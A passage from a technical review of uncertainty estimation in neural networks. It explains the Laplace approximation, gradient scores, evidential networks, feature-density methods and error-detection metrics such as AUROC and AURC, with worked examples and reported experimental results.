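Disagreement between adapters shows how much uncertainty the fine-tuning data leave about the correction to the pretrained model. It shows much less about uncertainty in the pretrained model itself, which is identical in every ensemble member. If the pretrained model has learned a false date from the web and the date isn't in the fine-tuning data, every member will probably repeat the error.

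An epinet is smaller still. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes it as an extra network that takes the main network's last features and a random noise vector, and adds a correction to the logits. A frozen copy of the epinet adds variation that training can cancel only where there are data. To estimate uncertainty, the method runs each input with 20 noise vectors and computes the mutual information between the noise and the predicted class. Here too the main network is fixed, so an unfamiliar image that produces familiar features can get a low uncertainty estimate.

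### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and estimates how far its weights could move without fitting the data much worse. If the training loss is the log loss plus a penalty on large weights, it equals minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. Near its lowest point w*, the loss is roughly a bowl:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)′ H (w − w*)

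H is the curvature matrix, which records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Turning the loss back into a probability gives a bell curve over the weights, centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹. The data constrain the weights tightly in directions where the loss rises steeply and only loosely where it is flat, since many values there fit the data about equally well.

Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of features z. The variance of its output is then

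variance = z′H⁻¹z

A small example shows how this estimate depends on the training data. Suppose a model has two features and is trained on 100 examples with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). If the noise variance and the prior variance of each weight are both 1, H has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Features of the new input | Variance of the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 |
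| (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | 4.50 |

The output is about 50 times as uncertain for the rare feature as for the common one, and even more uncertain when the rare feature is unusually strong. In a two-class classifier, each training example's contribution to H is also multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so examples that the network classifies with high confidence hardly constrain the weights.

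H is the main computational burden because it has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Developers often keep only the diagonal, which ignores how weights vary together, or apply the method only to the last layer, which treats the features as known. Computing H also requires the training data or similar data. The Laplace approximation describes only the area around one solution, so it leaves out any equally good solutions that training from another starting point would have reached.

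### Gradient norms

Grünefeld and colleagues simplify the Laplace approach so that it works on a large language model whose training data are not available. Let g be the gradient of a predicted probability, which lists how much the probability would change for a small change in each weight. For small changes,

variance of the probability ≈ g′ Cov(w) g

The Laplace approximation would use H⁻¹ as the covariance of the weights, but this method assumes that all the weights vary independently and by the same amount. The variance is then proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the gradient g, which takes one backward pass through the unmodified model to compute. For a reply made up of several text fragments, the method averages the fragments' probabilities before taking the gradient, so one pass is still enough.

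The assumption of equal variation looks crude. The best argument given for it is that computing the curvature from only part of the training data, the obvious alternative for someone without all of it, can be worse. In an experiment with a text classifier trained on 20 newsgroups, each curvature estimate computed from one group of topics gave too little uncertainty to those topics. When the curvature came from computing posts, uncertainty relative to the average was 0.28 times its proper level on computing posts and 1.88 times its proper level on political and religious discussions. The equal-variation assumption matched the ranking from the full data more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the partial estimates.

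They also compared the gradient score with a slow but accurate sampling method on small problems. For classifiers, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and the Laplace approximation did little better. For nonlinear regression, the Laplace approximation reached 0.97 and the gradient score 0.81. Agreement was worst for medium-sized networks and improved again in larger ones. The sampling method was practical only up to about a million weights. An approximation that needed less computation extended the comparison to about 100 million weights, but the language models had billions.

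The simplified score measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, but it no longer reflects how many examples support each weight. In the example with two features, the gradient of the output is z, so the common feature and the rare one both score 1. The score is also very small when a classifier is confident, so a confident mistake would usually get a low score. For the last layer of a two-class classifier, the score equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared length of z, so for the same z it is more than 600 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

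The results on language models fit this pattern. Grünefeld and colleagues tested four models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
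|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p), from the average probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

They argue that the combined score works best when plausible answers conflict. But most of its performance comes from p(1 − p), which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC by 0.03 on TruthfulQA and by an insignificant amount on TriviaQA.

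The method is 46 to 107 times as fast as the alternatives tested. But the scale of its scores is unknown and differs between models, so a threshold chosen for one model may fail on another. A classifier trained on the scores of three models to predict which answers were correct did no better than chance on the fourth. The paper concludes that the results vary too much for the score to be reliable for individual answers.

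### Evidential networks

An evidential network directly outputs a distribution over probability vectors. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each of the K classes. If S is the sum of these parameters, the average probability of class k is αₖ/S. The larger S is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around that average.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* sets out the usual steps, which come from 2018 work by Sensoy and colleagues. The network computes a logit for each class and replaces negative logits with zero. The result counts as evidence for the class, and adding 1 gives the class's parameter αₖ. The uncertainty score is K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the parameters.

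| Evidence for cat, car and frog | Average probabilities | K/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

The network could in principle use the top row for an image unlike anything in its training data, and the middle row for a familiar but ambiguous one. An ordinary classifier would give the same three probabilities in both cases. The method needs only one network and one run, which explains much of its appeal, but it is difficult because the training data contain labels without amounts of evidence.

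Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine what the training loss rewards. One common loss draws a probability θ from the network's distribution, scores it against the label y and averages the result. With the squared error, the average is

average of (θ − y)² = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

Any spread in the distribution adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the distribution is concentrated at a single point. For a coin, that point is the observed share of heads, whether the coin was tossed ten times or a million. A network that minimises this loss therefore shows no uncertainty about the coin's bias, even when it has almost no data.

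Developers counter this by adding a penalty of strength λ for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best distribution, on a scale from 0 for a single point to about 10 for a uniform one.

| Penalty λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
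| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The entropy depends as much on the developer's choice of λ as on the data. A λ of 0.1 with 1,000 tosses gives the same entropy as a λ of 10 with 100,000 tosses.

The simulation makes the method look better than the loss defined in the paper would. In the simulation, entropy falls as the number of tosses divided by λ grows, which is what happens when the penalty is applied once to the whole sample. The loss as defined adds the penalty for every toss, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. As a result, for a given share of heads, the best distribution is as wide after 100,000 tosses as after 10.

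### Why labels can't reward an honest report

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no loss function gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting an honest distribution over the possible probabilities. Such a loss would be the equivalent of a proper scoring rule for these distributions.

The core of the problem fits in a few lines. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair. Another knows that it is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Both expect heads with probability 0.5. If a loss L depends on a report R and the next toss, both forecasters expect the same loss from R:

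0.5 × L(R, heads) + 0.5 × L(R, tails)

The same report is therefore best for both of them. Their honest reports differ, so no loss can make honesty the only best choice for both. This holds for any two beliefs with the same average, so scoring reports against labels can reward the right average but not the right spread.

The paper's theorem also states that, under certain conditions, no loss is proper even in the weaker sense that no report scores better than the honest one, though others may tie with it. This claim is too strong. One set of conditions covers continuous losses that give a better score to whichever report assigns the observed label the higher average probability. With two classes, the Brier score of that average meets these conditions, yet it is proper in the weaker sense. This doesn't help evidential networks, because every report with the same average gets the same score.

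The argument depends on scoring one label at a time. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, while two tosses of a two-headed or two-tailed coin always match. A loss that scores pairs of labels could therefore distinguish the two forecasters, but most datasets have only one label per input. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning how uncertain the model is requires a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the method reports.

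### Replies to the result

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, accept the conclusion but correct the 2022 proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive λ makes the loss infinite for such a distribution, so a weak penalty gives a very narrow distribution instead.

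They then work out what several popular evidential losses aim for. With unlimited data and the log loss, the best Dirichlet parameters are

αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. The sum S is therefore K + 1/λ for every input of the kind the network trained on. With ten classes, K/S is 0.5 if λ is 0.1, and 0.001 if λ is 0.0001. It depends on a setting that the developer chose before training, not on how much the network has learned. In their experiments, mutual information stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

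Evidential networks sometimes detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them to energy-based detectors, which are trained to output a single number that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. S can separate them in the same way without measuring ignorance. In their tests, smaller values of λ, which set a higher target for familiar inputs, consistently improved detection.

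In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) drew 100 new training sets from an artificial two-class problem, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference for evaluating evidential networks. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data, and none of the tested values of λ removed the difference.

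They describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total that the network divides among the training examples. Because this total is arbitrary, the size of the score should not be interpreted. The shares may still rank the examples usefully, which could explain good results on tasks that need only a ranking.

Another problem is that some losses score only the average prediction. Parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average of 0.5, so they have the same loss even though they represent very different levels of uncertainty. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same data with such a loss and no penalty, the parameters varied widely from run to run.

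Defenders now claim less for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, cites the criticism and uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Using the method as a heuristic is reasonable if someone tests the ranking on the task at hand. But Hofman and colleagues found evidential networks among the worst methods at deciding which predictions to withhold and at spotting very unfamiliar images. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the usual foundation with possibility theory, which grades how plausible each option is without requiring the grades to sum to 1.

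Shen and colleagues propose to fix this by supplying the missing training data. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to imitate the spread of their predictions. Its targets are now probability vectors instead of labels, so the argument about the two forecasters no longer applies. In their tests, uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and the method was among the best at detecting errors and unfamiliar images. Developers must train a whole ensemble but need only one network afterwards. Because that network learns only from the ensemble's disagreements, it also misses any uncertainty that the ensemble misses.

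### Distance and density in feature space

Another group of methods checks whether an input resembles the training data. These methods compare the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving a cat slightly to the left in an image changes most of them.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, works as follows:

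1. Train one classifier with two constraints on how it computes features, which are explained below.
2. Run the training set through it once and record the features. For each class, fit a bell curve with that class's mean and covariance.
3. For a new input, add up the heights of the bell curves at its features, weighted by how common each class is. A low total density means high epistemic uncertainty.
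4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, trust neither the entropy nor the prediction.

Suppose there is a single feature and two equally common classes, centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. For three inputs, the calculation gives:

| Feature value | Probability of the class at 4 | Entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
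| 0 (typical) | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 2 (ambiguous) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 12 (unfamiliar) | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.000000000000003 |

The classifier is most confident about the input farthest from its training data. Entropy therefore identifies the ambiguous input but misses this unfamiliar one, which density can identify.

Estimating uncertainty from a network's features works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. A classifier that separates cats from cars by detecting wheels may give a ship the same features as a cat, because neither has wheels. Researchers call this feature collapse. Residual connections and spectral normalisation are meant to prevent it by keeping distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, which helps keep different inputs apart. Spectral normalisation limits how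 much each layer can stretch distances, so that tiny changes to an input don't cause large changes in its features.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of clear handwritten digits and ambiguous ones that could plausibly have several labels, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. Density separated clothing from digits, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. This pattern appeared only in a network with both constraints. In two older architectures without them, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

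The distinction helped when the scores were used to choose which images to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by softmax entropy wasted labels on ambiguous digits, and accuracy never rose much above 50%. Choosing by low density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. An ensemble's mutual information also did well, but its total entropy did worse because it is high for ambiguous digits too.

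Density often matched ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown photographs of house numbers, density had an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as an ensemble of five. On ImageNet-O, a harder set of unfamiliar photographs, density scored 0.59 with a ResNet-50 under both constraints, compared with 0.55 for the mutual information of three networks. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, density scored 0.52 and the ensemble 0.57.

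Whether density measures epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. Mukhoti and colleagues use the term for a quantity that is high for a new input and falls once that input joins the training set, and a density-based score fits this definition. Grünefeld and colleagues object that Bayesian uncertainty depends on which weights remain plausible, not on the input's distance from the training data. A linear classifier can have low uncertainty about an input far from all its data, because every plausible boundary puts the input on the same side. This low uncertainty is justified only if the true boundary is a straight line. Density flags unfamiliar inputs without relying on that assumption, but it also flags harmless ones, and it does not flag a familiar kind of image that is mislabelled in the training set.

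### What each method treats as unknown

| Method | Treated as unknown | Taken as given | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Which solution training reaches from a random start | Data, labels and architecture | Several trainings, and a run per network |
| Ensemble of adapters | A small correction to the pretrained weights | The pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data | Several small trainings, and a run per adapter |
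| Epinet | A small correction to the logits | The main network and its features | A small extra network, and a run per noise vector |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are active | One trained network and its dropout rate | Many runs per input |
| Laplace approximation | Weights close to the trained ones | The solution that training found, and the prior | Computing the curvature from training data |
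| Gradient norm | Equal, independent changes to every weight | The trained weights, and a scale nobody knows | One backward pass per input |
| Evidential network | The class probabilities for each input | One trained network and the penalty λ | A special loss, then one run per input |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | Whether the input resembles the training data | The features and the training labels | Constraints on training, then one run per input |

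## Whether uncertainty scores identify errors and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can't directly check an estimate of a network's ignorance, because no dataset records how uncertain the network should be about each input. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that they usually judge the estimate by how well it separates a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones and how well it picks out inputs unlike the training data.

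### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets seven right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident and gives the error rate for the first answer alone, the first two together, and so on.

| Answers accepted | Confidence of the last one | Is the last one right? | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 |
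| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 0.30 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer at 0.92 ranks below three right answers, the one at 0.70 below six, and the one at 0.50 below all seven. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.76.

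Selective prediction lets a classifier decline to answer, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes as trading coverage for accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and the risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. In one example, risk rises from zero at 30% coverage to 25% at 40% coverage because of one confident mistake among four answers. A single mistake changes the risk this much only when there are few answers.

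The average of the last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is 0.153 here. Lower is better. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 0.065, and a random ranking would give 0.30 on average.

The AURC also depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose a second classifier gets nine of the ten images right, and its one mistake has the fifth-highest confidence. Its AUROC is only 0.44, worse than random ranking, but its AURC is 0.085, better than the first classifier's. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the AURC for this reason. A method that changes how a classifier trains could raise the AUROC just by adding mistakes that are easy to detect.

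Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, prefer the AUROC for comparing classifiers of very different accuracy. They imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

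| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coverage possible without errors | 0 | 0.40 |

Galil and colleagues consider model B better because an investor can act on the predictions made with 0.6 confidence and ignore the rest. But if a right prediction earns 1 and a wrong one loses L, model A earns 95 − 5L per 100 stocks and model B earns 40, so model B is better only if a wrong prediction loses more than 11 times what a right one earns.

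### Errors and unfamiliar inputs are different targets

Researchers test out-of-distribution detection by mixing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is then the chance that a random familiar input gets a lower uncertainty score than a random unfamiliar one. It does not depend on whether the classifier labels either input correctly.

An uncertainty score can be perfect at identifying errors and mediocre at identifying unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. Suppose blurred photos are unfamiliar to a classifier, which labels 90 of 100 clear photos and 60 of 100 blurred ones correctly. A score that flags all the blurred photos and no clear ones misses the 10 errors on clear photos and flags 60 blurred photos that were labeled correctly. A score that flags all the errors and nothing else misses those 60 blurred photos.

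| Score | AUROC for finding blurred photos | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect blur detector | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Perfect error detector | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The blur detector flags 60 blurred photos that the classifier labelled correctly, and misses its 10 mistakes on clear ones.

Jaeger and colleagues complain that most researchers working on out-of-distribution detection say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether their methods detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier distinguishes apes from bears. It may still recognise an ape of a kind missing from the training data, so flagging that image may gain nothing. If the picture shows a meerkat or a house number, every available answer is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the task depends on how researchers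 construct the unfamiliar examples.

### How well the top-class probability finds errors

Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using the probability of the predicted class as the score. The highest AUROC was 0.885, for a Vision Transformer. One Vision Transformer could reach 99% accuracy by classifying only 47% of the images, or 95% by classifying 80%.

A network's overall accuracy did not reliably indicate how well its confidence scores separated correct answers from errors. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small Vision Transformer, when both had to answer every input. But when the networks could decline inputs, EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeded 95% accuracy, however few it answered, while the Vision Transformer exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the inputs. The Vision Transformer is therefore more suitable for uses that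 require very few errors and allow more than half of the inputs to be declined.

Even when an uncertainty score catches most errors, most of the predictions it flags can be right. Galil and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that is about 95% accurate on all the images and 99.5% accurate on the most confident 80%. Out of 1,000 images, it gets about 50 wrong, 4 among the 800 most confident predictions and 46 among the other 200. Flagging those 200 catches 92% of the errors, but 77% of the flagged predictions are right.

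Good ranking and good calibration often go together, but not always. Across all 523 networks, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower calibration error (a rank correlation of −0.44). The correlation was stronger among 33 ResNets, at −0.74, but reversed among 28 XCiT networks, at 0.76. Temperature scaling, which can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes, improved the AUROC of most networks, but networks that needed a temperature above 1 more often got worse.

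The training method made a large difference. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved both AUROC and calibration more than any other technique tested, even when the imitated network was much worse on both. Galil and colleagues could not explain why, or why only some ways of training Vision Transformers gave such good rankings. The point at which training stops can also matter. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library with 26 evaluation metrics, saves a separate copy of the network for each of several metrics, because the copy that is best on one metric can be worse on another.

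### Whether other scores find errors better

The top-class probability should be hard to beat for identifying errors because, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, 1 minus the top probability is exactly the chance of a mistake. Another score can do better only by compensating for errors in the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* makes the more general point that, for selective prediction, the best uncertainty measure is the one that matches the task's loss.

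Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six image collections and tested how well uncertainty scores identified failures on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They compared the top probability with entropy, several dropout scores and specialised methods, including ConfidNet, which adds a trained component that estimates the probability of the correct class. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks, as the average percentage of errors among accepted answers (the AURC times 100).

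| Score | Wildlife photos | Tissue images | Shifted tissue images | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 6.2 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 28.9 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 29.0 |
| Top probability, averaged over dropout runs | 5.3 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 26.9 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 5.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 28.2 |

ConfidNet halved the figure on tissue images but more than doubled it on wildlife photos. None of the specialised methods beat the softmax scores across the whole range of failures. Averaging over 50 dropout runs helped in four of the five columns. Jaeger and colleagues found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate on CIFAR.

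Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that dropout consistently lowered the AUROC. But they compared the entropy from dropout with the ordinary top probability, so they changed both the network's predictions and the uncertainty score. Their result doesn't show that averaging the top probability over dropout runs would lower the AUROC.

Rounding may also have put the top probability at a disadvantage in some comparisons. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very confident network can assign many images a probability of exactly 1, which makes it impossible to rank them by confidence. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 with 16-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. The gain from 32 to 64 bits is larger than the improvement many new methods offer.

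In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested their own implementations of eighteen methods on ImageNet, using the same pretrained ResNet-50. For detecting errors, most had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but they made the classifier less accurate, and they lost their advantage when accuracy was measured only on the images that remained after the most uncertain ones were removed. Hofman and colleagues similarly found that the uncertainty scores of evidential networks were among the worst for choosing which predictions to withhold.

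Hofman and colleagues found some methods that beat a single ResNet-50 at withholding predictions. Some of these represent uncertainty as a distribution over probability vectors and others as a credal set. The researchers conclude that how developers build the underlying ensemble matters more for this task than the mathematics used to describe it.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty differ in practice

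Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues as evidence against the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In that benchmark, average entropy and mutual information had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for every method that produced both.

Some of this correlation could reflect a real relationship, because networks train on fewer ambiguous images than clear ones in ImageNet. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement among human annotators and the networks' epistemic estimates. It was at most 0.45, so they attribute most of the rest of the original correlation to the formulas.

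One proposal is to use two unrelated methods. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary network and were unrelated to disagreement among annotators. It was also the best method at detecting mildly corrupted images.

A low correlation between two uncertainty scores is weak evidence on its own, since random numbers would have one too. The Mahalanobis method's success at detection was also narrow. Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it on the same corruptions, at the same strength, that they used in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger. The other score in the pair is also weak, because nearly all the methods, including the ordinary network, had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement.

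Jaeger and colleagues found no practical difference between the two kinds of estimate. Mutual information had no advantage even on new classes, where it was expected to have one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* reports a better result for mutual information, which was the most reliable of three epistemic measures at detecting images unlike CIFAR-10. It cautions that this can depend on the kind of unfamiliar image and the test set-up.

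### When the images change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration worsened with stronger distortion. Ensembles of ten networks degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images gave good calibration on similar images, but calibration error rose sharply as distortion increased.

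Ovadia and colleagues mainly measured whether predicted probabilities were accurate. Uncertainty scores can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones when those probabilities are poorly calibrated. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant as corruption reduced accuracy from 78.5% to below 25%.

Even if AUROC stays constant, a fixed threshold accepts a larger share of wrong answers as accuracy falls. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, whatever the corruption. At an accuracy of 78.5%, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. At an accuracy of 25%, about 43% are. The score ranks answers equally well in both cases, but at the lower accuracy there are more wrong answers to accept and fewer right ones.

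On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks may be more robust because they were trained on a wide range of natural images. For nine of their thirteen tasks, the methods ranked very differently on the two datasets, which is a problem because researchers often test methods on CIFAR-10. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the density method that matched an ensemble when CIFAR-10 networks were given images of house numbers, was the worst at detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.675.

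### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common kind of network gives one class a probability close to 1 on sufficiently extreme inputs. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. They divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

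Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The argument then has three steps:

1. The regions are convex (a straight line can't leave one and come back) and there are finitely many, so beyond some α the input stays in one region.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for the class and aₖ is the constant.
3. The gap between the top logit and each of the others therefore grows in proportion to α, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 1.

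If there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.3α, the top probability is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a temperature of 2 only doubles the α needed for the same confidence.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical weights in a region. It covers almost every direction; the exceptions are those in which two classes tie for the highest score. Hein and colleagues also show that a network whose units respond more weakly as inputs move away from the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities on distant inputs, so softmax alone does not cause the high confidence.

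The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then lowered any value above the maximum to the maximum to make the images valid again, and the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of them. At a factor of 8.1, nearly nine in ten values would be at the maximum, so such an image is mostly white.

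Adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them, including on the highest-confidence variation found near each one, can reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut average confidence on photos of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Average confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, was still 0.76.

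In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) extend the theory to ensembles and to inputs with a single extreme feature, such as a patient record with a lab result entered in the wrong unit, making it a thousand times too large. They prove that as one feature grows without limit, top probability, entropy, mutual information and the variance between networks all approach fixed values. The proof assumes ReLU networks and a final region in which every logit depends on every feature. On artificial two-dimensional data, they find large open areas of constant uncertainty around the training points, including for ensembles.

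Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, because the scores approach a fixed value as inputs move away from the training data. That value can still be high. If one network settles on "cat" and another on "car", their mutual information approaches 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two networks, and the pair flags every distant input in that direction. If both settle on "car", the mutual information approaches zero. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine which of these cases occurs. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the level seems to depend on how much the networks disagree. An ensemble trained to have more diverse members showed fewer areas of constant uncertainty.

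### Why softmax still works moderately well

Softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar images despite these theorems. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 across datasets and networks, and say that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The ordinary networks of Hein and colleagues gave similar results, including an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting house numbers with their CIFAR-10 network.

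Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the features just before the final layer. Training makes a network respond to features that distinguish its classes, such as fur or wheels. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the network responds more weakly. A weaker response shrinks all the logits together, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. For example, halving logits of (6, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) lowers the top probability from 0.995 to 0.91, and halving them again to (1.5, 0, 0) lowers it to 0.69.

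Pearce and colleagues showed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the ones that produced the highest confidence were noisy but had features of digits. Training tends to space the classes evenly in feature space, which leaves more room for unfamiliar images to fall into low-confidence areas. When the researchers forced an uneven arrangement on a small network, its accuracy barely changed but it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

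They then asked why softmax confidence sometimes fails. An unfamiliar image's features may lie beyond those of the training images in a direction where confidence is high (extrapolation), as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Or its features may overlap with those of familiar images (feature collapse), which no score based on those features can detect. To separate the causes, they fitted a density score to the same features. They attributed density's improvement over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguous training images, and they attributed the unfamiliar images that density still missed to overlap.

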